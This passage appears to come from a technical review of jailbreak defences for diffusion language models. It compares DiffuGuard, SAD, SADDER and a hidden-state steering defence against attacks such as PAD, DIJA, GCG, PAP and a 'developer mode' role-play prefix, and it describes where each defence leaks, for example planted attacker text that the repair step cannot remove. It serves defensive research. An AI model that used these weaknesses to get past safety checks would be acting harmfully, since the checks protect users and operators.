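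Many of Dream's answers in that test were also unreadable. The researchers called an answer broken if it was empty, repeated tokens more than three times, or contained tokens that were neither English nor numbers. Across three attacks on the JailbreakBench requests, between 89.0% and 96.7% of Dream's answers were broken with DiffuGuard, compared with at most 7.0% without it. On LLaDA, between 1.1% and 8.7% were broken with DiffuGuard. The judge that Li and colleagues used had instructions to count filler and irrelevant text as safe, so some of the repairs that lowered the ASR may have produced no usable answer.

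### Why so little can stay

ASR depends heavily on the share of the block that DiffuGuard erases. The table gives ASRs in per cent, and its first row shows DiffuGuard's random ordering without repair.

| Share remasked | Tokens left of 128 | LLaDA, PAD | LLaDA, DIJA | Dream, PAD | Dream, DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 90.00 | 98.08 | 98.08 | 80.19 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 88.08 | 63.27 | 76.35 | 22.50 |
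| 0.85 | 19 | 79.23 | 57.88 | 54.04 | 14.62 |
| 0.90 | 13 | 59.62 | 51.92 | 31.15 | 6.94 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 30.77 | 26.54 | 11.75 | 4.05 |

Erasing three quarters of LLaDA's answer to a PAD prompt, and forbidding every erased word, lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by only 2 points. Reducing the number of surviving tokens from 13 to 6 lowers it by 29 points.

Most of the benefit comes when the remasked share $\gamma$ is close to 1, partly because the decoder chooses positions at random. Suppose that eight words in the answer carry the harmful plan, and that the repair fails if any of them survives. The chance that at least one does is about $1-\gamma^8$, which is 90% at a share of 0.75, 73% at 0.85, 57% at 0.90 and 34% at 0.95. These numbers are close to the PAD results on LLaDA, although the choice of eight is arbitrary and one surviving word won't always ruin a repair.

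Results from Yamabe and Sakuma's anchoring attack support the same conclusion. Its ASR on LLaDA was 44.0% with about 4 planted tokens, 68.7% with 8 and 88.7% with 16. The repaired drafts follow a similar curve, with 30.8% for 6 leftover tokens, 59.6% for 13 and 79.2% for 19. The comparison is rough because the requests, attacks and judges were different, but a block with a few leftover tokens is in much the same state as a new draft with a few planted tokens.

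Raising the share also increases the number of banned words from 96 to about 122 and the number of tokens per step from 12 to about 15. Both changes are small next to the fivefold fall in surviving tokens, so that fall is the more likely cause. The sweep measured only ASR, so it doesn't show how readable the answers were at a share of 0.95.

It would seem better to erase only the harmful words. *Targeted Remasking* makes this argument with a simple model in which each of $N_c$ correct tokens contributes a positive amount $s_+$ to the quality of the context and each of $N_e$ wrong ones a negative amount $s_-$. If the decoder remasks a share $\sigma$ at random, what remains is worth

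$$Q_{\text{random}}=(1-\sigma)\,(N_c s_+ + N_e s_-),$$

whereas erasing exactly the wrong tokens leaves $Q_{\text{targeted}}=N_c s_+$. With 40 harmful tokens among 128, a random 90% repair leaves about 4 harmful tokens and 9 harmless ones, and a perfectly targeted one leaves 88 harmless tokens and nothing else.

The weak point is the assumption that each token contributes separately. In a set of dangerous instructions, words like "Step 2", "then" and "carefully" are harmless individually, but together they leave gaps that only more instructions will fit.

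A Sudoku test shows how serious this problem can be. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned LLaDA on 4×4 puzzles, where every cell has exactly one correct digit. For 77 puzzles that the model had failed, the paper used the solutions to remask exactly the wrong cells, and the model then solved only 6. Remasking some of the later reasoning as well raised this to 13. Choosing the best amount to remask for each puzzle, again using the solution, raised it only to 15.

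They also reopened single wrong cells while the model was still writing. On average, the model gave the old wrong digit a probability of 0.869 when the decoder reopened the cell immediately and 0.962 when it waited 16 steps. The two averages cover somewhat different sets of cells, so they don't show how the probability of any one error changes over time. In both cases, the rest of the draft strongly supported the mistake.

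At temperature zero, the same network makes the same prediction when given the same draft. A repair therefore has to change the context the model reads, the tokens it may write, or its internal state while it writes them. Random sampling can sometimes avoid the unsafe text without such a change, but it will mostly return the text that the context favours. DiffuGuard changes the context by erasing most of the answer, and it changes the permitted tokens by banning some tokens.

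Masking a suspect token at least removes that token's own influence. Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, tested each detector with both masking and overwriting, and masking gave better results on ordinary tasks with every detector. In "I went to X and visited the □ Tower", the place name at X strongly affects the prediction for the blank. Overwriting X with another wrong name would mislead the model again, while masking it leaves the prediction to the rest of the sentence. However, the model may refill a masked position with a similar token that the detector flags again. Yao prevents endless loops by reopening each position at most three times, and DiffuGuard avoids them by repairing only once.

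### Erasing the request as well

In a jailbreak, much of the context that supports the harmful answer is in the prompt, which DiffuGuard doesn't change. Lee and colleagues' recovery step changes the prompt too. When their classifier flags the first 32-token block, the decoder masks the whole block and 80% of the prompt tokens. The model then fills in the masked positions while the defence steers its hidden states towards safe text. The model can still choose the original tokens again.

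Much of the defence's effect appears to come from masking the prompt. Against DIJA on the JailbreakBench requests, the full defence lowered LLaDA's ASR from 85.5% to 63.4%. When it rewrote the block under steering but left the attacker's text in place, ASR fell only to 82.0%.

The researchers then varied the share of the prompt that the decoder erased. When they raised it from 60% to 100%, DIJA's attack success rate fell from 77.9% to 26.5%, while refusals on XSTest rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%. They concluded that attacks depend on the exact content of the prompt and that harmless requests survive partial erasure relatively well.

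They attribute these figures to Dream, but the numbers fit LLaDA better. According to the same judge, DIJA's ASR without a defence was 78.0% on LLaDA and 64.3% on Dream. At the standard 80% setting, LLaDA refused 13.8% of the XSTest prompts and Dream refused 23.7%, a rate outside the range of the sweep. The earlier experiment on when to check the draft may have the same labelling problem, because its best result for Dream, 59.3%, is also the figure they report for a single check on LLaDA. If both experiments used LLaDA, a late check was about as bad as no defence, rather than worse, and erasing 60% of the prompt had practically no effect, since the resulting ASR of 77.9% nearly equals LLaDA's undefended rate.

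It is surprising that 26.5% of attacks still succeed when the decoder is set to erase the entire prompt, because erasing it leaves no request to comply with. The simplest explanation is that the detector missed those drafts, so the decoder never erased anything. If so, about a quarter of the attacks got past the detector, and no change to the repair could stop them. Some of the attacker's text may also have been in the answer beyond the first block, where the repair would not have reached it.

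A repair can make the model answer a request that a harmless user never made. Take the request "How do I kill a Python process that has stopped responding on my old laptop", and count each word as one token. Masking 80% of the 15 words leaves three. If those are "kill", "process" and "laptop", the model can probably reconstruct the question. But if the words are masked at random, the chance that both "kill" and "process" remain is only 1 in 35. If "do", "that" and "my" remain instead, the model has to make up a request and then answer it.

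More words remain after the erasure when the prompt is longer, but they may not include the ones that state the request. A 500-token jailbreak keeps about 100 tokens, most of them from the story around the request, and a 15-token request inside that story shrinks to about three. This should help against attacks. But if a harmless user pastes in a long document and asks a short question about it, the question would shrink too, and the model might respond to the document without knowing what the user wanted.

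The XSTest figures can't reveal this failure. Lee and colleagues told the judge for that test to count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant, so an answer to a completely different question would count as helpful. On the attack prompts, a harmless answer to a different question would count as safe. The small rise in refusals therefore doesn't show that harmless requests survive erasure. The refusal rate was only 17.0% even when the whole prompt was erased and nothing of the request remained. It more likely stayed low because the detector flags few harmless requests and the model usually writes something for those it does flag.

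A false alarm may be worse for the user here than an ordinary refusal. A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the question, but a fluent answer to a slightly different question is harder to notice, especially if the missing words were a "not", a dose or a date. A system that rewrites requests could show the user the new version, or keep the original and compare the final answer with it. Measuring the damage would require checking whether the system answers flagged harmless prompts correctly.

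### How reasoning methods repair their answers

Methods that repair wrong answers also face the problem of a draft that supports its own mistake. *LOCKR* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) studies mathematics problems where the model settles on a wrong number early and keeps it. Halfway through generation, the method checks whether the answer has stayed the same over the second half of the steps so far. If it has, a small network uses the hidden states from those steps to estimate the risk that the answer is wrong.

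When the risk is high, LOCKR tries to repair the answer eight times. Each attempt goes back to a different saved draft, from 10% to 80% of the way through the original generation, and reopens a different amount of text around the answer, with a nominal budget between 32 and 256 tokens. The model then continues generating at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its choices much more varied. A second network scores the eight results from their hidden states, and a final classifier picks one using this score and other information, such as how many attempts agree.

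LOCKR raised accuracy by 2.21 to 5.37 points across five combinations of models and datasets, and took 1.8 to 2.6 times as much denoising work. It ran the repair on 22% to 41% of the problems. The gains are modest partly because all eight of the model's attempts were often wrong, and in those cases no method of choosing between them could have helped. In a test where half the original answers were wrong, DiffusionGemma found the right answer in at least one attempt for about 46% of those wrong answers on its easiest dataset, but for only about 25% on its hardest.

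After their Sudoku tests, Oh and colleagues developed DiVR, a method that regenerates whole blocks. It scores the draft after every 32-token block and, if the score is low, writes four alternatives from the same starting point. Most successful repairs began in the first block, including 114 of 154 on school mathematics problems. A new first block starts from the prompt alone, whereas later blocks inherit any mistakes in earlier ones.

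Erasing an answer and trying again helps less against a jailbreak than on a mathematics problem. A mathematics problem is a reliable starting point for another attempt. After a jailbreak, the model restarts from the attacker's prompt, so eight attempts may produce eight versions of the same harmful answer. This is a good reason for a safety repair to alter the prompt, despite the risk to harmless users.

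LOCKR chooses among several attempts, and DiVR keeps the original block unless an alternative scores higher. In its main test on the school mathematics problems, DiVR corrected 154 wrong answers and spoiled 20 right ones. DiffuGuard and the recovery step of Lee and colleagues produce one replacement and keep it without checking it, so they can turn a good answer into a bad one. A safety defence could improve on this by writing several replacements and having a detector that judges responses, such as LLaDA-Guard, compare them with the original. This would take more computing time, but only for flagged drafts.

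A safety defence could also return a standard refusal whenever the alarm goes off, which is an acceptable response to any request that is really harmful. Mathematics has no equivalent stock answer. A refusal would need no extra denoising steps, and the model would have no chance to write the harmful text again. Neither safety team compared its repair with this alternative. Rewriting has an advantage only when the alarm may be false, because a good repair could still give the user a useful answer. Forbidding the original answer's words or erasing most of the question seems a poor way to produce one.

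## Pushing every denoising step away from unsafe text

DiffuGuard and the recovery step of Lee and colleagues rewrite text after the decoder has committed it, when much of the draft already supports the harmful answer. Steering changes the network's predictions on each pass, before the decoder commits them, by altering either the hidden states behind the predictions or the probabilities themselves.

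### Steering the hidden states

The defence by Lee and colleagues checks the first block with a classifier and steers the draft throughout generation. It uses one direction in the space of hidden states to estimate risk and another to push the draft towards safety.

They built the gating direction from pairs of harmful and harmless requests, each followed by a completely blank answer. They averaged the hidden states over the blank positions at one layer and took the difference:

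$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{gate}}=\text{normalise}\left(\mathbb{E}[\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}}]-\mathbb{E}[\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}}]\right).$$

To compute the steering direction $\mathbf{v}_{\text{steer}}$, they compared a refusal with a compliant answer to the same request. They masked the same random positions in both, averaged the hidden states at those positions, and subtracted the compliant average from the refusal average. They did this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 80% of the answer masked and averaged the results. Since both answers follow the same request, most of the topic should cancel out and leave the difference between refusing and complying. Pushing against the gating direction instead might only change the topic.

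At each step the defence averages the hidden states of the committed tokens, or of the masks at step 1, when there are no committed tokens. It projects this average $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ onto the gating direction and turns the score into a gate between 0 and 1:

$$s=\bar{\mathbf{h}}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{gate}},\qquad g=\text{clip}\left(\frac{s-\tau}{\delta},\,0,\,1\right).$$

It then shifts the hidden state at every masked position $j$:

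$$\mathbf{h}_j\leftarrow\mathbf{h}_j+g\,\alpha\,r\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{steer}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the maximum strength and $r$ adjusts for the scale of the hidden states at that layer. For example, with $\tau=2$ and $\delta=4$, a score of 1 leaves the predictions unchanged, a score of 3 applies a quarter of the full push, and a score of 6 or more applies the full push. The gate uses an earlier layer than the one it shifts, so both operations fit into a single pass.

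Timing may be a weakness, because the harmful signal in LLaDA's first block starts weak and grows, so the gate may open widest after the decoder has committed the most influential tokens. The push also can't change text an attacker has planted, which may be why rewriting under steering did so little against DIJA when the attacker's prompt stayed in place.

### Subtracting the unsafe prediction

The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) changes the probabilities and doesn't need hidden states. In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) adapted it from a method for steering image generators away from unsafe pictures.

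Suppose that all the text a model has learned from is either safe or unsafe. Given the current draft, let $\pi$ be the probability that the finished text is unsafe. The model's prediction $p$ for a position is then a mixture of what it would predict in each case:

$$p=(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{safe}}+\pi\,p_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Solving for the safe part gives the theorem behind SAD:

$$p_{\text{safe}}=p+\beta\,(p-p_{\text{unsafe}}),\qquad \beta=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

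The strength $\beta$ is the odds that the text is unsafe. As an example, take one position with three possible tokens: a harmful one, a refusal and something else. The model predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the unsafe estimate is (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the strength is 0.5, which corresponds to a one-in-three chance that the text is unsafe. The corrected prediction is

$$(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)+0.5\,(-0.3,\,0.3,\,0)=(0.45,\,0.45,\,0.1).$$

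The refusal has drawn level with the harmful token, and any stronger push would put it ahead. A strength above 2 would make the harmful token's probability negative. This cannot happen with exact values, but it can with estimates, so the working version of SAD makes the correction to the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$p'\;\propto\;p\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{unsafe}}}\right)^{\beta}.$$

A tiny minimum value for $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ prevents division by zero. This version pushes in the same direction but can do so much harder. With the published minimum and the same strength of 0.5, the example changes from a tie to a near-certain refusal, at about (0.02, 0.98, 0.00).

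### Estimating what unsafe text would say

SAD estimates $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ from a set of harmful texts, and Yusuf and colleagues recommend 500 to 1,000 of them. It weights each reference by the probability that masking it at random would produce the current draft. If each token stays visible with probability $a$, and the draft has $k$ visible tokens and $m$ masks, the weight of reference $r$ is proportional to

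$$q(\mathcal{T}\mid r)=\begin{cases}a^{k}(1-a)^{m} & \text{if every visible token matches } r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The unsafe estimate for a token at a given position is the weighted share of references that have that token there. Suppose the references are "Sure here is how", "Sure you can start" and "First take the lid", and the draft is "Sure □ □ □". Only the first two references match "Sure", so each gets half the weight, and the unsafe estimate for position 2 is 0.5 for "here" and 0.5 for "you". If the decoder then commits "the" at position 3, no reference matches both words, so all the weights are zero and there is no estimate.

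With real drafts this happens within a few steps, because the model is writing its own text rather than restoring a reference. SAD therefore uses a relaxed weight that multiplies the score by a very small number, instead of zero, for each mismatch. It also divides the logarithm of the score by the length of the reference, because a product of more than a hundred small numbers would round to zero.

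The division makes the weights much more even. With a vocabulary of about 126,000 tokens, like LLaDA's, one extra matching token raises the weight of a 128-token reference by only about 10%. In the early steps, the unsafe estimate is therefore close to the token frequencies of the references at each position, whatever the draft contains. Tokens must also be in the same position to match, so a harmful phrase that starts one position later than in the reference doesn't count as a match.

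SAD sets the strength to $\eta\hat\beta$, where $\hat\beta$ is the average relaxed score and $\eta$ is a constant tuned by hand. Computing the exact odds would also require comparing the draft with all safe text, which means most of the training data. Yusuf and colleagues point out that without that comparison, SAD can't distinguish a draft that resembles the unsafe references from one that resembles everything. In the extreme case, a blank draft fits every reference perfectly, so $\hat\beta$ is about 1 and SAD starts at full strength even if the user has asked for a recipe.

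The push then fades as the draft fills with other words. When a quarter of the tokens are visible and none matches a reference, $\hat\beta$ has fallen to about 0.03. SAD also switches off after roughly the first quarter of the steps. Work on image generation had shown that strong guidance late in the process damages the output, and in a masked model a late push cannot change committed tokens. In tests, guidance that began after the first quarter had little effect, and longer guidance reduced quality without making the answers safer.

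### How far the proof reaches

Yusuf and colleagues describe SAD as steering text towards "provably safe regions". The theorem is correct, but it assumes a perfect model, the exact unsafe prediction and the exact odds. SAD replaces these with a trained network, a few hundred references and a hand-tuned constant. It also compares a prediction made for the user's request with an unsafe estimate that ignores the request, so the two no longer belong to the same mixture. The same paper says SAD is "not a safety certificate" and gives no bound on its error. Their follow-up, *The Tokens Strike Back*, states that the practical version has no theoretical safety guarantee.

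Even exact values would not guarantee safe text from a decoder that commits several tokens at once. Suppose "□ the □" has only two safe completions, "kill the process" and "thank the nurse", and they are equally likely. The exact safe prediction then gives each of these words a probability of one half at its position. A decoder that draws both words independently in the same step writes "kill the nurse" a quarter of the time. In SAD's jailbreak tests, the decoder committed two tokens per step.

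### What SAD achieved

SAD made unsafe text somewhat less common when models continued toxic passages from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. Llama Guard 3 labelled 19.8% of the base LLaDA model's continuations unsafe without SAD and 14.8% with it. For MDLM, an earlier masked diffusion model, the rate fell from 38.4% to 32.6%. These tests used references from the same collection as the prompts. With references from two other collections, the rate for LLaDA fell by only 2.2 and 3.8 percentage points, so an operator needs references that resemble the text to be avoided.

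SAD did not reduce fluency in these tests. On MDLM, the similarity of harmless continuations to the human originals barely changed, and in a smaller test of 100 toxic prompts, perplexity fell from 49.0 to 34.6. LLaDA produced 18% fewer answers per second when SAD was active for 64 of 256 steps, and 37% fewer when it was active for 192. The number of references hardly affected speed.

For the jailbreak tests, Yusuf and colleagues used WildJailbreak prompts and combined SAD with other defences. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, measured with a HarmBench classifier.

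| Model and attack | No defence | Self-reminder | DiffuGuard | SAD | DiffuGuard and SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 45.6 | 15.6 | 46.4 | 29.6 | 30.2 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 59.5 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 57.4 | 50.9 |
| LLaDA-1.5, PAD | 43.6 | 10.8 | 45.2 | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 64.3 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Dream, PAD | 15.4 | 8.8 | 17.4 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Dream, DIJA | 61.7 | 60.3 | 6.4 | 54.8 | 3.1 |

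SAD clearly helps the two LLaDA models against PAD, where DiffuGuard has no effect, but a self-reminder helps more and takes far less work. Against DIJA, SAD lowers the attack's success rate by only 1.5 to 6.9 points, and DiffuGuard does better on all three models. The figures probably overstate SAD's effect, because they come from whichever settings gave the lowest success rate. The effect was also smaller under a second judge, Llama Guard 3. Adding SAD to DiffuGuard on LLaDA lowered PAD's success rate by 16.2 points according to the HarmBench classifier but by 6.0 according to Llama Guard.

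One DIJA example shows why planted text is a problem for this approach. The prompt was an unfinished plan for a campaign against hiring disabled people. With SAD, Dream filled the first blank with an aim of raising awareness of prejudice, but a later one with "Increase inclusion of able-bodied candidates in the workplace". Llama Guard labelled the answer safe, which Yusuf and colleagues consider partly wrong.

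### Correcting only the suspicious positions

SAD pushes at every masked position, including those where the model was about to write something harmless. SADDER, which Yusuf and colleagues published in October 2026, adds a gate for each position. It compares the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_j$ with the average hidden states of harmful and safe answers. If $\mathbf{m}$ is the midpoint between the two averages and $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction from the safe one to the harmful one, the score is

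$$s_j=(\mathbf{h}_j-\mathbf{m})\cdot\mathbf{v}.$$

SADDER applies the SAD correction only when the score is positive, which means that the hidden state is closer to the harmful average than to the safe one. For example, if the harmful average is (5, 1) and the safe average is (1, 1), the midpoint is (3, 1) and the direction is (1, 0). A position with hidden state (4, 6) scores 1 and gets the correction, while one with hidden state (2, 0) scores −1 and keeps its original prediction.

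Yusuf and colleagues prove a version of the safety theorem for single positions. It requires the push at each position to equal the odds that the position is unsafe. SADDER, as they ran it, gives every flagged position the same push and the others none, so the proof doesn't cover it.

They tested it on 600 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that they had not used for tuning. The table shows results for the base version of LLaDA, which wrote 32 tokens per prompt. "Best of 2" and "best of 8" mean writing 2 or 8 answers and keeping the one a separate model rates safest.

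| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Perplexity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts | Network passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 21.1 | 17.5 | 32 |
| SAD | 32.4 | 29.3 | 30.0 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4 | 42.1 | 18.4 | 32 |
| Hidden-state steering with remasking | 22.4 | 225 | 21.6 | 62 |
| Best of 2 | 30.6 | 20.9 | 17.5 | 64 |
| Best of 8 | 19.0 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 256 |

SADDER has little effect on harmless text, but its answers to toxic prompts are less fluent than SAD's. The steering row appears to be based on an earlier version of the defence by Lee and colleagues. That version has no adaptive gate, so its poor fluency may not carry over to the current one. Best of 2 is almost as safe as SADDER and much more fluent on toxic prompts, but it needs twice as many passes. SADDER is also not consistently safer than SAD, which had the lower unsafe rate on Dream and on prompts from BeaverTails.

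It is doubtful that the gate finds the right positions. Yusuf and colleagues compared it with a gate that opened at the same number of randomly chosen positions. Across two models and two sets of prompts, SADDER was clearly safer than the random gate in one of the four comparisons, by 3.3 points, and clearly less safe in another, by 3.4 points. The other two differences were within the margin of error. Some of the gain in quality may therefore come from correcting fewer positions.

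SADDER also works on models trained with uniform noise. The share of positions that the gate flags generally rises during denoising. A masked model has already committed the token by the time a late flag appears, but a uniform-noise model can still replace it. SADDER was tested on two research models of this kind, UDLM and Duo, neither of which is a large chat model like DiffusionGemma. On UDLM, it lowered the unsafe rate from 68.5% to 45.9%, compared with 47.4% for the best SAD setting. On Duo, SAD was safer at every strength. The unsafe rate there was 51.3% without a defence, and reached 41.1% with SAD and 43.6% with SADDER. On both models, SADDER's harmless continuations stayed closer to the human originals than SAD's did.

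### A harder test against jailbreaks

The jailbreak tests of SADDER used 100 HarmBench requests that were not used in tuning. One version of SADDER began with a warm-up that applied SAD at every masked position for the first few steps. DiffuGuard also ran in two versions, only one of which could rewrite the attacker's fixed text. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, measured with the HarmBench classifier, except in the last column, which gives the perplexity of Dream's answers to PAD.

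| Defence | LLaDA, DIJA | LLaDA, PAD | Dream, DIJA | Dream, PAD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 58.7 | 82.0 | 51.7 | 8.5 |
| SAD | 77.0 | 63.3 | 85.3 | 52.7 | 9.5 |
| SADDER | 79.0 | 57.7 | 77.7 | 52.7 | 9.6 |
| SADDER with warm-up | 78.3 | 57.0 | 78.7 | 42.7 | 10.4 |
| DiffuGuard, attack text fixed | 70.7 | 57.3 | 69.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 |
| DiffuGuard, attack text rewritable | 42.7 | 34.3 | 33.3 | 12.0 | 687 |

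SAD's earlier gain against PAD on LLaDA has disappeared. The change of requests is unlikely to be the main reason, because SAD also lowered PAD's success on HarmBench requests by 10.5 points in the first paper. The references and decoder settings differ too, so the cause is unclear, but operators can't count on the earlier gains carrying over. SADDER's only clear gain is against PAD on Dream, where the warm-up version lowered the success rate by 9 points. The drop was also 9 points with Llama Guard as the judge, but with a third judge, WildGuard, the share of answers rated harmful rose slightly, from 66% to 69%.

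DiffuGuard's much larger reductions depend on rewriting the attacker's text, and the answers become far less fluent. Their perplexity was 687, so many were probably close to unreadable. With this rewriting, Llama Guard labelled 84.0% of Dream's answers to DIJA unsafe, compared with 80.7% without a defence. The HarmBench classifier may be recording broken answers as failed attacks. SAD and SADDER need no extra passes through the network, while DiffuGuard with rewriting took 137 passes instead of 92 for DIJA and 125 instead of 116 for PAD.

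### Fewer refusals

Steering away from unsafe text also changed how often the models refused, and sometimes they unexpectedly refused less. On the openly harmful requests in AdvBench, the share of LLaDA's answers containing a standard refusal phrase fell from 99.6% to 3.5% with SAD, but the HarmBench classifier still detected no successful attacks. Yusuf and colleagues attribute the drop to answers that discuss the topic without being harmful.

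The formula suggests another cause. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.9 at a given position, and 5% of the references have that word there. At the strength of 2 used for LLaDA, a word with a probability of only 0.001 would overtake it in the first step if no reference had that word there. If even a few harmful references begin with "I", SAD would push the model away from its usual "I'm sorry". The model might then refuse in other words, which a list of phrases would miss. In the tests of SADDER with warm-up, matching the opening phrase found refusals in only 53.5% of LLaDA's answers to dangerous prompts from XSTest, while WildGuard found them in 97.5%.

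The same version also lowered over-refusal on Dream. By WildGuard's labels, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Dream refused fell from 55.5% to 17.9%, compared with 58.0% under SAD and 64.1% under the more aggressive DiffuGuard. However, the share of dangerous XSTest prompts that received harmful answers rose from zero to 6.9%.

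## Protection, quality and speed against known attacks

SAD and SADDER only change the model's predictions. DiffuGuard and the defence by Lee and colleagues also detect attacks and rewrite text, and both teams tested their complete systems against several attacks. Each paper reports a large drop in harmful answers, but their results for one of the models differ sharply, and some of the losses in quality or speed are much larger than the summaries suggest.

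### What lies behind DiffuGuard's 14.7%

Li and colleagues report in their abstract that DiffuGuard lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 47.9% to 14.7% across six kinds of jailbreak. The 14.7% figure is for DiffuGuard combined with a self-reminder, compared with 27.8% for DiffuGuard alone and 33.1% for the reminder alone.

The tests covered LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, Dream and MMaDA. Four of the attacks started from the openly harmful requests in AdvBench, and the other two used ready-made jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and JailbreakBench. The comparison also included a perplexity filter, which refuses any prompt to which a separate language model assigns too low a probability. The table gives ASRs in per cent, averaged over the four models.

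| Attack set | No defence | Perplexity filter | DiffuGuard | Self-reminder | DiffuGuard and self-reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 31.9 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| JailbreakBench | 28.4 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| PAD | 95.0 | 85.1 | 52.1 | 55.6 | 27.9 |
| DIJA | 98.7 | 88.9 | 41.1 | 97.7 | 27.9 |
| AutoDAN | 26.4 | 23.5 | 18.7 | 15.3 | 10.9 |
| GCG | 6.9 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
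| All six | 47.9 | 41.9 | 27.8 | 33.1 | 14.7 |

PAD and DIJA succeed at least 87% of the time on every undefended model, so they make up two thirds of the average attack success rate without a defence. They account for about five sixths of DiffuGuard's improvement. On the other four sets, DiffuGuard lowers the average from 23.4% to 18.4%, while the reminder lowers it to 11.3%. If the customers of a hosted service can only send ordinary text, a reminder in the system prompt would probably protect it better than DiffuGuard.

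The GCG row adds little because the attack was weak. Li and colleagues optimised its prompts on an autoregressive model, Llama-3-8B, then reused them on four diffusion models, and they failed every time on three of these. On the fourth, MMaDA, the perplexity filter cut their success rate from 27.40% to zero, while DiffuGuard cut it only to 17.41%. GCG did better in work by He and colleagues and by Yamabe and Sakuma, who optimised the prompts on the diffusion model itself.

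Results also differ between models. The next table gives the average ASR over the six attack sets for each one.

| Model | No defence | DiffuGuard | Self-reminder | DiffuGuard and self-reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47.14 | 31.13 | 30.36 | 17.50 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 46.73 | 31.99 | 28.19 | 13.35 |
| Dream | 34.85 | 7.57 | 34.01 | 9.44 |
| MMaDA | 62.73 | 40.40 | 39.65 | 18.34 |

On three of the four models, the reminder alone does slightly better than DiffuGuard alone. DiffuGuard's lead in the overall average comes entirely from Dream, where it blocks nearly all DIJA attacks.

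The reminder and DiffuGuard work well together on LLaDA-1.5. DIJA succeeds 97.31% of the time against the reminder, 51.54% against DiffuGuard and 19.04% against both. The reminder probably has little influence while the attacker's text determines the answer. Once DiffuGuard has blanked most of the block, the model rewrites it with the reminder in its prompt. On Dream, however, adding the reminder to DiffuGuard raises DIJA's success rate from 6.94% to 14.26%.

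For disguised requests, the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence. Without defences, Dream gave harmful answers to 3.30% of the WildJailbreak prompts and MMaDA to 72.75%. LLaDA gave harmful answers to 8.50% even with both defences. Li and colleagues suggest two explanations, which have not been tested directly. Dream may have inherited safe behaviour from Qwen2.5-7B, the autoregressive model whose weights it started from, and MMaDA may have lost some of its safety when its developers trained it for long chains of reasoning.

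### Which part of DiffuGuard does the work

The ablation by Li and colleagues removes either the noise or the audit and repair. The figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Components | LLaDA, WildJailbreak | LLaDA, PAD | LLaDA, DIJA | Dream, WildJailbreak | Dream, PAD | Dream, DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.95 | 93.65 | 98.65 | 3.30 | 99.23 | 99.23 |
| Noise only | 21.00 | 90.00 | 98.08 | 2.35 | 98.08 | 80.19 |
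| Audit and repair only | 23.95 | 63.08 | 51.92 | 3.30 | 34.62 | 8.08 |
| Both | 21.00 | 59.62 | 51.92 | 2.35 | 34.04 | 7.71 |

The repair provides nearly all the protection against PAD and DIJA, and the noise provides all of the small gain on WildJailbreak. Adding the noise to the repair lowers PAD's success on LLaDA by another 3.5 points, but differences of about that size also appear between runs. For example, PAD's success against the complete system on Dream is 34.04% here and 31.15% in the main results, and a separate sweep of the noise setting gives 62.12% on LLaDA instead of 59.62%. An operator worried only about PAD and DIJA could therefore leave out the noise and avoid the drop in mathematics performance it causes.

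The ablation doesn't include AutoDAN. In the main results, DiffuGuard without the reminder lowers AutoDAN's success rate on LLaDA only from 39.23% to 31.54%. Elsewhere the paper gives 16.73% for the noise alone, but this is almost certainly a copying error, because adding the repair would otherwise nearly double the rate.

### The defence by Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues tested their defence on requests from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Besides DIJA, they used two attacks that change only the prompt. One is a long role-play prefix that tells the model to act as an unrestricted "developer mode" version of ChatGPT. The other, PAP, uses a language model to rewrite the request persuasively, here by citing an expert's endorsement. Lee and colleagues ran each test three times and averaged the verdicts of two judges, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss. The table shows the ASRs for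 LLaDA on JailbreakBench, in per cent.

| Defence | Role-play prefix | PAP | DIJA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 6.2 | 85.5 | 41.4 |
| Self-reminder | 63.7 | 0.2 | 88.4 | 50.7 |
| DiffuGuard | 14.1 | 9.8 | 76.5 | 33.5 |
| Lee and colleagues' defence | 0.7 | 4.2 | 63.4 | 22.7 |

Their defence has the lowest average, but more than half of the improvement comes from stopping the role-play prefix almost completely. DIJA still succeeds on nearly two thirds of the requests. The pattern is similar on the other two collections. The average falls from 50.4% to 24.9% on one, where DIJA still succeeds 64.1% of the time, and from 47.5% to 25.6% on the other, where it succeeds 70.1% of the time.

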